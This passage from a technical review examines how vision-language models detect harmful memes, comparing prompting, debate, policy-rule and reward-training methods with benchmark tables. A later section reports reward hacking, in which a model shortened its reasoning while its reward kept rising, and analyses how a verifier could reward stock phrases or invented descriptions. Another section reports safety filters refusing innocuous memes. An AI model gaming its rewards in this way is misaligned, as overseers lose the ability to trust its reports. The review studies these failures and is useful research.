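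Saha and colleagues measured how common such failures are by having GPT-5.4-mini, another OpenAI model, compare the open models' explanations with ones that people had checked and edited. The open models described the image and text largely correctly at least 87.5 percent of the time, but they explained the harm correctly in only 52.1 to 76.0 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt.

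Some of the gap comes from false alarms as well as from failures to connect image and text. Half of the 96 memes are harmless, and the correct explanation for these is that the meme has benign intent. With the label-first prompt, the open models wrongly flagged about 25 to 41 of the 48 harmless memes, or 26 to 43 percent of the whole set. An explanation of why a harmless meme is harmful can hardly match the reference, so these false alarms alone could account for most of the 24 to 48 percent of explanations that failed. Scoring harmful and harmless memes separately would show how often the models miss or invent connections between image and text.

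### Reasoning with human-written guidance

*U-CoT+*, the system in *Read as You See*, takes separation further by not giving the image to the model that decides. A small vision-language model first describes the meme in general terms. If the meme shows people, the system asks separate questions about their race, gender, disability, appearance and fame, because models trained to be cautious often write just "a person". A text-only language model merges the answers into one description, then reasons from it step by step using human-written guidelines for the dataset.

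The researchers based these guidelines on each dataset's definitions, annotation rules and typical memes. They instructed the model to look for implied meanings, not to assume a playful tone, and to check the meme against known patterns such as jokes about women's domestic roles, and they listed exceptions. The table shows macro-F1 with and without the guidelines, and for a vision-language model that reasons from the picture itself.

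| Model and input | Hateful Memes | HarMeme (COVID-19) | MAMI | PrideMM | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, picture | 62.7 | 60.3 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, description | 66.5 | 59.8 | 70.6 | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, description and guidelines | 67.5 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 66.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, description | 70.0 | 51.5 | 76.4 | 66.5 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, description and guidelines | 72.4 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 71.4 | 65.4 |

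Among models of the same size, replacing the picture with a description improved scores on three of these datasets, made almost no difference on HarMeme and lowered them by 6 points on PrideMM. Better descriptions from GPT-4o mini didn't consistently improve the results, so the small model's ability to interpret images doesn't seem to be the main limit.

The guidelines helped everywhere, but the gain for the larger model was 30.5 points on HarMeme and only 2.4 on Hateful Memes. HarMeme defines harm unusually broadly, and a model can't infer that definition from the word "harmful". The guidelines are external knowledge in the strict sense, and here they mostly supply the labelling policy. Rephrasing, shuffling or modifying them still left an average gain of 28.6 points on HarMeme, so their exact wording hardly matters. Labelled examples in the prompt added only 1.8 points.

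Guidelines can also introduce shortcuts. *Read as You See* acknowledges that the exceptions often reflect biases in a dataset's annotation, and a model that follows them will reproduce those biases. In one example, a meme about a Middle Eastern man mentions a plane. The model took this as a reference to wealth until it was given guidelines, when it recognised an allusion to the 9/11 attacks and correctly flagged the meme. But a model told to look for sinister implications might also flag a holiday photograph of the same man boarding a plane. Changing the caption while keeping the picture would test for this error.

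Other errors come from relying too closely on the guidelines. The PrideMM guidelines concentrate on LGBTQ+ issues, so the model missed an attack on vegans. It also labeled as harmless a meme that the annotators considered harmful to Joe Biden, because it wrongly identified LGBTQ+ people as the target and applied the wrong rules.

On Hateful Memes, U-CoT+ comes close to several fine-tuned systems but not to the strongest one. Its best accuracy with a small model describing the memes was 72.9 percent. Among systems trained on labelled memes, IntMeme reached 71.5 percent, ProCap 75.1 percent and the retrieval-trained system of Mei and colleagues 82.1 percent. *ExPO-HM* reports that prompted systems that explain before deciding do worse than systems simply fine-tuned on labels, partly because their explanations identify the wrong target or policy violation.

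### Debates between models

A model that settles on one interpretation of a meme early may never evaluate the other. *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating an argument for each. Its system, ExplainHM, tells the vision-language model LLaVA that a meme is harmless and has it explain why, then tells it that the same meme is harmful and again has it explain why. LLaVA then picks the more convincing argument. Finally, a smaller language model, fine-tuned on labelled memes, receives the picture, the caption and both arguments, with LLaVA's choice first, and outputs the label.

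The table gives macro-F1 for versions of the system.

| System | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, direct answer | 46.5 | 49.7 | 34.9 |
| LLaVA, choosing after the debate | 56.6 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
| Trained judge, no debate | 73.4 | 81.4 | 88.2 |
| Trained judge, debate in fixed order | 70.9 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| Full system | 75.4 | 86.4 | 90.7 |

The debate clearly improved LLaVA's own answers, but most of the final score comes from training the judge on labels. On Hateful Memes, the debate added 2 points to the trained judge, and only when the order of the arguments also revealed LLaVA's preference. In a fixed order, the same arguments lowered the score. *MIND* (2025) describes another debate system, in which two models argue from different sets of insights and a third decides. It scored 60.7 on Hateful Memes without a judge trained on labels in *Read as You See*'s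 comparison.

The published scores for ExplainHM, the trained system, look too high. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* reran it, using validation memes to choose which version of the trained model to keep, and attributes the higher published scores to making that choice on the test memes. In the rerun, macro-F1 was 70.4 on Hateful Memes, with a larger test set, and 81.8 on Harm-C. On Harm-P, it was 58.6 after memes that appeared in both the training and test data were removed, compared with the published 90.7. Memorised duplicates may therefore explain much of trained models' apparent 25-point lead over U-CoT+ on Harm-P, although the two test sets aren't identical.

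Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *EXPLAINHM++*, found that debate without added information depends heavily on how well the models first interpreted the meme. If neither model identifies a machine as printing counterfeit money, debating the meme won't reveal it. The researchers added retrieved memes to the debate and report better results than earlier systems on three datasets. The new version changes both the information and the reasoning, so its improvement isn't evidence for debate alone.

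### Applying written rules

A platform's intended decision rule is its policy, so a model should be able to identify which parts of the policy apply. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit, TikTok and other platforms on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. It broke the policies into 93 minimal rules and recorded 92 relations between them. For example, one rule bans depictions of sexual violence, and another overrides it when someone shares the content to condemn the violence.

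The benchmark has 2,166 image-text cases. The post contains enough evidence to decide in 918 of them, while the verdict in the other 1,248 depends on missing context, such as whether the audience includes children or whether the purpose is medical. The table gives the best score among ten models for each task, along with the average for two human experts on a subset. Scores in the first four rows are macro-F1.

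| Task | Best model | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the rules that a post meets | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules relate | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether the evidence is sufficient | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the context is supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Decide correctly in every context for the same post | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4% | 84.2% |

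The last task resembles a counterfactual test, except that the post stays fixed and its context changes. Models often got a post right in some contexts but not in all of them. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the gap between models and experts may now be smaller.

LlavaGuard, the safety classifier that Ghosh and colleagues used as a tool, shows most clearly how a model can learn only part of a policy. It had the highest F1 for rules about visible content, 83.7, but scored 35.9 for rules about a post's purpose and zero for recognising that one rule overrides another. Such a classifier may flag a wound in a first-aid lesson because it recognises the wound but not the exception. Its earlier error of flagging soldiers with lawful weapons fits this pattern.

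Lu and colleagues also tested two ways to help models decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Listing the separate rules and their relations changed macro-F1 by −3.8 to +5.5 points. Guiding the model through a reasoning process changed it by −4.4 to +2.2 points, averaging almost zero across nine models.

These small effects are consistent with the large gain from U-CoT+'s guidelines on HarMeme. Every prompt in *RuleSafe-VL* already contained the policy, so the aids only reorganised it, whereas the U-CoT+ baseline had no policy. The results suggest that telling a model the rules can help a great deal, while breaking down rules it already has, or telling it to think about them, helps much less.

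### Refusals before any reasoning

Reasoning also can't help if a system refuses to process the post. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from Hateful Memes and told it to analyse the image, the text and their combination before deciding. Of the 487 usable responses, 144 were refusals. The researchers then sent each refused image again without the separate text. The model still refused 72 of them. They attributed those refusals to the image and the other 72 to the text.

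The researchers conclude that separate image and text filters act before the model can reason about the image and text together. Some refused pictures were innocuous, including a Pride parade and a popular meme of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. If an operator treats a refusal as a "hateful" verdict, as the researchers did when scoring the model, such a filter works as a shortcut, because the image or the text alone determines the label.

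The even split between image and text is much less certain. The pictures in Hateful Memes have the captions printed on them, so the "image-only" test still contained the words. When GPT-4o mini accepted a picture on its own, the original refusal could have come from combining the picture with text or from the different instructions. There was no text-only test. The results table covers 343 answered memes, but its entries add up to 487, so the reported accuracy is hard to interpret.

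The finding concerns one small model from 2024, and its refusals may depend on the instructions. *Read as You See* used the same model and obtained descriptions good enough for U-CoT+ to reach 73.0 percent accuracy on Hateful Memes, which would be difficult if the model had refused nearly a third of the memes. GPT-5.5's good results on MuPHI don't show whether newer models also refuse, because MuPHI's images and texts are harmless on their own and shouldn't trigger a filter that checks them separately.

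### Does the reasoning cause the verdict?

The written explanation in ExplainHM mostly doesn't show what caused the system's decision. For every meme, LLaVA is told that the meme is harmful and writes an argument for why. The system displays that argument if it flags the meme. One example meme contrasts Donald Trump calling the coronavirus a hoax with his declaring an emergency two weeks later, and the explanation says that it could spread mistrust. The trained judge might instead have relied on Trump's face, since memes that show him are usually harmful in that dataset, and the displayed explanation would be the same.

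People can still find such explanations convincing, but that is no evidence that the explanations reflect how the system decided. Ten annotators rated LLaVA's explanations of 50 hateful memes 3.75 out of 5 for persuasiveness and human-written ones 2.78. In a larger sample, LLaVA's explanations were also about nine times as long as the human-written ones on average.

When a single model reasons before giving a verdict, its reasoning text can affect that verdict, but the available results suggest that it doesn't always. In Saha and colleagues' evaluation, the open models' explanations supported their own labels in 70.8 to 95.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and prompt. In the rest, the verdict came from something other than the stated reasons. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict with the label-first and separate-description prompts in 89 of 96 cases, so writing the descriptions rarely changed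 its verdict. It may have reasoned internally with both prompts.

*ExPO-HM* proposes a measure called conditional decision entropy:

*H*(*d* | *e*, *x*) = −Σ P(*d* | *e*, *x*) × ln P(*d* | *e*, *x*)

where *x* is the meme, *e* the explanation and *d* the decision. It is low when the model is sure of its decision after writing the explanation. But it can't show that the explanation made the model sure. Suppose one model flags the rose meme with 99 percent probability whatever it writes. Another flags it with 99 percent probability after half of its explanations and clears it with 99 percent probability after the other half. The entropy is 0.056 for both, although the explanation matters only in the second model.

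Subtracting this value from *H*(*d* | *x*), the entropy of the decision when the explanation is not fixed, distinguishes the two models. The difference is the mutual information between explanation and decision for that meme, which is zero for the first model and 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.64 for the second. Even so, the second model's higher value could arise because its explanation opens with the verdict and adds the reasons afterwards.

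Editing the reasoning gives a more specific test. U-CoT+ is well suited to this because the deciding model never receives the picture, so the written description is its only information about the image. Researchers could replace "roses" with "a skunk" in the description, leave the caption unchanged, and have the model reason again. If it still classifies the meme as a compliment, it isn't using the description. They could then restore the roses but insert a reasoning step that wrongly describes the compliment as an insult. If the verdict doesn't change, the model is deciding from the description and caption, and its written reasoning has little effect.

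## Training a model's reasoning with rewards

Training can change how a model reasons, whereas a prompt can only draw on reasoning the model already produces. The simplest approach is to train the model to imitate written explanations, but this can make its classifications worse. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on explanations followed by labels, and it scored a macro-F1 of 78.4 on MuPHI, compared with 90.0 after training on labels alone. In the meme that puts "look like a million bucks" on a machine printing $100 bills, the model trained on explanations described both the machine and the phrase correctly. But it had learned what an explanation looks like and not the inference that makes this meme harmful, so it called the message one of "financial empowerment" and labelled the meme harmless.

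With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanations and training favours those that earn a high reward. Whether this reduces shortcuts depends on what the reward measures.

### How GRPO compares answers

The main systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training post, the model writes several answers, each with an explanation and a verdict, and a reward function gives each answer *i* a number *rᵢ*. The program converts these numbers into advantages:

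*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) ÷ std(*r*)

The mean and the standard deviation cover only the answers to that post. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, by maximising the average of

min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *Aᵢ*)

Here *ρᵢ* is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio, so with *ε* = 0.2, a good answer brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 percent. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

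Suppose a model must classify a picture of roses with the compliment "love the way you smell today" written over it. The model writes four answers, and each gets a reward of 1 for the correct label, "harmless", or 0 for the wrong one.

| Explanation | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roses make the caption a compliment | Harmless | 1 | +1 |
| Memes about smell are only jokes | Harmless | 1 | +1 |
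| The caption mocks someone's smell | Harmful | 0 | −1 |
| The flowers are there to cover a bad smell | Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The second explanation does not use the picture, and the same reasoning would also clear the skunk meme, which is an insult. It still gets the same advantage as the first because any explanation that ends in the right word gets the same reward. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces the bad argument along with the correct verdict.

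Exceptions such as the rose meme should weaken a shortcut, but a model trained with GRPO can learn from them only if its sampled answers differ. If all four verdicts are wrong, the rewards are identical and every advantage is zero. A model that flags the rose meme 95 percent of the time gets all four answers wrong in 0.95⁴ = 81 percent of attempts, and with groups of eight it gets all eight wrong in 66 percent. A strong shortcut is therefore hard to unlearn through GRPO with a label reward, because a confident mistake usually causes no update, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy it causes the largest one.

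### Learning the policy before the verdict

*ExPO-HM* found that plain GRPO didn't help on Hateful Memes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a macro-F1 of 75.0 when fine-tuned to give the label directly, and 74.5 when trained with GRPO to write an explanation first. The paper attributes this to explanations that miss the target or the type of attack, and to a yes-or-no reward too weak to correct them. The paper's own method imitates how platforms train human moderators.

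The model first learns from a policy manual. A human expert wrote one for each dataset by condensing its annotation guidelines into a short list. For Hateful Memes, the manual defines seven types of attack and five protected groups. "Inferiority", for instance, means claiming that a group is less worthy or less important. With the manual in the prompt, the model learns to name the categories that apply to each meme.

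The next stage is GRPO, which uses only the detailed categories for the first half of the training steps, then an equal mix of these and the yes-or-no question for the second half. Explanations for the yes-or-no question averaged 52 tokens with this order and 28 with standard GRPO.

The last component is a bonus based on conditional decision entropy, the paper's measure of the model's remaining uncertainty after it writes its explanation. The table gives the sum of the label reward and this bonus. The bonus changes gradually between the two entropy levels.

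| Decision | Entropy 0.1 or less (at least about 98 percent sure) | Entropy 0.5 or more (at most about 80 percent sure) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | −0.05 | 0.20 |

The ablation adds the components one at a time. A language model rated the explanations from 0 to 10 against human-written ones.

| Training | Macro-F1, hateful or not | Micro-F1, type of attack | Explanation rating |
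|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 5.2 |
| With policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 5.6 |
| With detailed categories first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 5.8 |
| With entropy bonus (full ExPO-HM) | 81.1 | 75.6 | 6.2 |

RA-HMD, which trains with retrieved neighbours, scored 80.2, 0.9 points below ExPO-HM. That gap is about nine of the 1,000 test memes, so it could be chance. ExPO-HM also led by 1.3 points on MAMI and 0.9 on PrideMM, which makes a small real advantage more plausible.

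The rewards work only after suitable initial fine-tuning. GRPO with detailed categories first and the entropy bonus reached 73.3 without initial fine-tuning and 73.5 after fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels. It reached 79.2 after fine-tuning on human-written explanations, 78.9 on detailed labels and 81.1 on the policy manual. Detailed labels alone don't explain the gain, since the plain GRPO model also started from them and stayed at 74.5.

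These rewards do not require the model to give up a shortcut. In the earlier example, a surface cue predicts the label 90 percent of the time, while the model reads the relation between image and text correctly 80 percent of the time. A model that always follows the cue with full confidence gets an average reward of 0.9 × 1.20 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.075. A model that relies on the relation, and is confident when right and unsure when wrong, gets 0.8 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 1.00. The shortcut still gets the higher reward because the bonus depends on confidence and correctness.

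The trained model is also very confident when it is wrong. On the Hateful Memes validation set, the 7-billion-parameter version had an average entropy of 0.019 for right decisions and 0.048 for wrong ones, both well below 0.1, the threshold under which a decision counts as confident. *ExPO-HM* reports better calibration than plain GRPO, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true label, fell from 0.287 to 0.214. But a model that is always certain and wrong 21 percent of the time would score 0.21, so much of this improvement may come from making fewer errors.

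One example the paper presents as a success looks like a shortcut that remained after training. A hateful meme shows a person covered in soap suds, with a caption about too much soap in the dishwasher. Plain GRPO classified the meme as not hateful. ExPO-HM flagged it, with the explanation that the "derogatory term 'dishwasher'" reduces a person to a machine. The explanation doesn't mention women, although the insult depends on a stereotype about them. A model that treats the word "dishwasher" as hateful could produce the same explanation for a harmless joke.

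In four of the paper's six such examples, the ExPO-HM explanation describes the meme as "dehumanizing". This is the most common attack label in the training data (1,318 memes), so it is a good guess even when a model misinterprets the joke. Human reviewers still rated the explanations more helpful than those from plain GRPO, at 2.2 versus 1.6 out of 4.

*ExPO-HM* trained and tested each model on the same dataset and doesn't report how often a model classified both members of a counterfactual pair correctly. Its results therefore show better in-domain detection, but not whether the models relied less on shortcuts.

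### Rewarding the link between image and text

Saha and colleagues reward the explanation as well as the label. Their method, Compositional Harm Interpretation Learning (CHIL), starts with fine-tuning on labels and then uses GRPO with eight answers per post. The model has to describe the image and text, infer what they mean together and give a verdict. The reward is

*R* = *R*ₒᵤₜ + 0.4 × *c* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) ÷ 9

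where *R*ₒᵤₜ is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An answer without the required parts gets −1 and no further scoring. The three scores come from a verifier, a separate language model with 4 billion parameters that doesn't change during training. It rates the explanation from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria:

- *s*₁: the explanation connects a specific part of the image to a specific part of the text and derives a meaning from the combination.
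- *s*₂: each step follows from evidence that the model has stated, and the explanation uses the post's words accurately.
- *s*₃: the verdict follows from the explanation.

The factor *c* is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0.25 if it is wrong. A correct verdict therefore earns between 1.0 and 1.4, and a wrong one between −1.0 and −0.9, so a wrong verdict always earns less than a correct one, however eloquent the reasoning. The verifier receives neither the picture nor the correct label.

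Of the four explanations of the rose meme, the first and last, which connect the flowers to the caption, might score 9 out of 9, and the other two might score 3.

| Explanation | Verdict | CHIL reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roses make the caption a compliment | Harmless | 1.40 | +1.12 |
| Memes about smell are only jokes | Harmless | 1.13 | +0.88 |
| The caption mocks someone's smell | Harmful | −0.97 | −1.03 |
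| The flowers are there to cover a bad smell | Harmful | −0.90 | −0.97 |

The explanation that ignores the picture still gets a large positive advantage, because the advantage depends mostly on whether the verdict is right. The verifier has much more effect when every verdict is right. If two of those answers have sound explanations and two ignore the picture, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, so training suppresses the explanations that ignore the picture.

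When every verdict is wrong, however, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.25, so the best-argued wrong answer gets a full positive advantage. Training would then reinforce the claim that the flowers cover a bad smell. Saha and colleagues kept some credit for wrong answers so that the model could still learn to reason on posts it misjudges. On posts where a strong shortcut gives the wrong answer, that credit could teach the model to defend the shortcut more skilfully. They didn't measure how often this happens.

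### CHIL's transfer results

Saha and colleagues trained three vision-language models on each of four datasets. When the training set was MuPHI, Harm-C (COVID-19) or Harm-P (US politics), CHIL improved macro-F1 over label training in all 27 cross-dataset comparisons, averaging 2.5 points. It also raised eight of the nine in-domain scores.

The consistency is impressive, but the 27 results come from only nine combinations of model and training set, and the gains vary widely. InternVL3 trained on Harm-C gained 11.8 points on Harm-P but only 0.1 on MuPHI, where one meme changes the score by about one point.

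The verifier doesn't seem to cause the improvement. In an ablation with MuPHI as the training set, Saha and colleagues compared label training, GRPO with only the label reward, and full CHIL. The table gives average macro-F1 on the other three datasets.

| Model | Label training | GRPO, label reward only | GRPO with verifier (CHIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.2 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
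| InternVL3-8B | 57.7 | 55.5 | 53.9 |

Adding the verifier changed transfer by −1.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points, all within the variation between runs. For the two Qwen models, GRPO with a label reward produced all of the gain. InternVL3 ended below its starting point, which seems inconsistent with the claim that all 27 transfers improved, unless the ablation used different runs.

The verifier improved the model's explanations of harm but not its detection of harm on unfamiliar data. A different language model scored the explanations by comparing them with human-written ones, and the average score for identifying why a meme is harmful rose by 0.10 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 3.

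The verifier may matter more on other training sets. When Qwen2.5-VL was trained and tested on Harm-C, it reached a macro-F1 of 55.0 with the label reward alone, 74.2 with plain label training and 77.0 with CHIL. Saha and colleagues don't report how the label reward alone affected transfer from Harm-C.

The counterfactual results are also mixed. On MuPHI's text counterfactuals, the correct flip rate rose for all three models, by at most 3.8 points. On the image counterfactuals in Hateful Memes, it rose by 5.4 points for Qwen3-VL, 4.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.5 for InternVL3.

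Qwen2.5-VL's improvement on image counterfactuals is misleading. Its correct flip rate rose from 16.3 to 20.6 percent, but its overall flip rate rose more, from 18.5 to 30.9 percent, so the share of pairs with both labels wrong grew from 2.2 to 10.3 percent. These rates imply that accuracy on the pairs fell from 57.1 to 55.2 percent, even though the model became more sensitive to changes in the image.

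A discrepancy from the earlier flip tests also remains after CHIL training. Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.9 on MuPHI's test memes but had a correct flip rate of 25.1 percent on MuPHI's pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 62 percent. A change of prompt could have explained such a gap for the label-trained version, but that explanation is less plausible here because CHIL trains the model to write its reasoning.

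### Why training on Hateful Memes made transfer worse

With Hateful Memes as the training set, CHIL raised the in-domain score by an average of 8.9 points but lowered seven of the nine transfer scores. The table gives macro-F1 before and after CHIL.

| Model | Hateful Memes | MuPHI | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 → 68.0 | 75.0 → 70.2 | 53.6 → 49.6 | 53.2 → 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4 → 78.5 | 66.5 → 49.6 | 44.6 → 39.3 | 54.4 → 47.4 |
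| InternVL3-8B | 60.0 → 63.5 | 80.0 → 71.4 | 60.7 → 62.8 | 56.9 → 55.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL had by far the largest in-domain gain, 18.1 points, and the largest average transfer loss, 9.7 points. Part of the gain comes from a weak starting point, since *ExPO-HM* got 75.0 from the same model with label training alone, though on a different set of test memes. The label reward alone brought Qwen2.5-VL to 77.9, so the verifier contributed little to the in-domain gain.

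Other evidence casts doubt on Saha and colleagues' suggestion that Hateful Memes has inconsistent labels and that CHIL amplified them. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025) created MemeMind by relabelling memes from five datasets under a single definition of harm. They changed 36.2 percent of the labels from Hateful Memes and 36.5 percent of those from HarMeme, the COVID-19 collection. These changes mostly reflect different definitions, but they give no sign that Hateful Memes is less consistent than HarMeme, and CHIL transferred well from HarMeme's COVID-19 memes.

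Another experiment by Saha and colleagues counts against their explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on a mixture of MuPHI and Hateful Memes, and it averaged 63.0 on Harm-C and Harm-P, compared with 63.2 after the same amount of training on MuPHI alone. If the labels in Hateful Memes were bad enough to damage transfer, the model trained on the mixture should have scored noticeably lower, unless MuPHI's cleaner examples compensated.

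The Hateful Memes definition of hate is narrower than MuPHI's definition of harm, which could explain some of the losses. Only 12 of the 48 harmful memes in MuPHI's test set are hate speech, and the rest involve fraud, pornography or physical harm. A perfect hate detector would catch only those 12 and score a macro-F1 of 56. As Qwen2.5-VL gets better at applying the Hateful Memes definition, its MuPHI score could fall towards 56 even if it learned no shortcut. This can't explain its score of 39.3 on Harm-C, where a perfect detector of attacks on communities would score about 62 by the earlier rough calculation.

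Shortcuts specific to Hateful Memes would produce the same pattern of higher in-domain scores and worse transfer, and would be consistent with the increase in pairs with both labels wrong. The verifier's first criterion may also suit this dataset poorly. More than half of the hateful training memes are hateful because of the image or the text alone, and a correct explanation of such a meme may earn few points for connecting the two. The model could learn to invent connections, which would mislead it on other datasets.

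Training on Hateful Memes with only the label reward and testing on the other three datasets would show whether the verifier contributes to the losses. Relabelling the test sets under the Hateful Memes policy would separate the effect of the definition from the effect of shortcuts.

### Explanations that satisfy the reward

Models trained with rewards can learn to satisfy the scoring rule instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues observed this in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on Hateful Memes and on ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes labelled for propaganda. They rewarded the correct label, the required format, an explanation of about 100 words and similarity to a reference explanation. The model's outputs became shorter while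 its reward kept rising, particularly on ArMeme, because it could score well with almost no private reasoning.

Macro-F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.80 on Hateful Memes and from 0.577 to 0.597 on ArMeme after a reward was added for reasoning above a minimum length. But a model can easily reach that length with irrelevant sentences, which count as much as useful ones.

The same study shows how a reward can strengthen a model's existing bias. Kmainasi and colleagues continued training on unlabelled memes, treating the majority verdict among the model's own answers as correct. On Hateful Memes, the model then recognised 92.2 percent of harmless memes, up from 87.5 percent, but caught 64.4 percent of hateful ones, down from 72.9 percent. The model already leaned towards "not hateful", and the majority vote rewarded it for leaning further. A shortcut that determines most of the sampled answers would grow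 stronger in the same way. On ArMeme, which has four classes, this training improved macro-F1 by 1.5 points. The study didn't test whether a model trained on one dataset works on the other.

Gu and colleagues used more specific rewards for MemeGuard, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on MemeMind. The model first learns to describe memes, then to write reasoning with a label, and finally trains with GRPO. In the last stage, it earns rewards for the correct label, a description similar to the reference, the correct answer for each of five categories of harm, and a correct judgement at the end of its reasoning.

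MemeGuard's F1 on MemeMind was 85.7, compared with 82.5 when the last two stages used only labels. On PrideMM, which it wasn't trained on, its F1 was 78.1, compared with 74.0 for the same model with plain fine-tuning on MemeMind and 78.4 for RA-HMD trained on PrideMM itself. This is better evidence of transfer than *ExPO-HM* offers, but Gu and colleagues didn't test the labels-only version on PrideMM, so the gain there could come from the first stage or from GRPO with labels. Their evidence for better explanations is weak because they used the same kinds of similarity scores that the model was trained to maximise.

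MemeGuard can describe a meme correctly and still misclassify it. One meme shows a woman with a black eye and the caption "a man who has to mark his territory is a coward". MemeGuard correctly described the injury and the criticism of the man, but flagged the meme for normalising violence. It applied the policy as if showing an injury meant approving of it. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) separates describing content from applying policy, which makes errors like this one easier to locate.

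CHIL's verifier could also create a new shortcut. Its instructions list words that often signal a connection between image and text, such as "juxtaposition", "reinforces" and "stereotype". The instructions limit credit to real connections, but a small language model may sometimes give credit for the words alone. A model in training could then learn to write "the juxtaposition reinforces a stereotype" whenever it flags a meme.

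False descriptions are a more serious weakness, because the verifier can't compare them with the picture. Suppose a model correctly flags the skunk meme but describes the animal as a pile of rubbish. The explanation can still earn full marks, because the rubbish fits the caption, the verdict follows from the description, and the verdict meets the requirement to be correct.

The improved ratings from a separate judge suggest that CHIL's explanations aren't just empty phrases. That judge compared them with human-written explanations, which the verifier never received. However, it scored some of the same qualities as the verifier, including a connection between image and text, so it may also give higher ratings to the phrasing that the verifier rewards.

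Researchers could test the verifier by giving it explanations with only the key fact changed, such as "roses" in place of "a skunk". They could also track the verifier's scores and human ratings of the same explanations during training. If the verifier's scores kept rising while the human ratings stayed flat, the model would be learning to score higher without explaining better.
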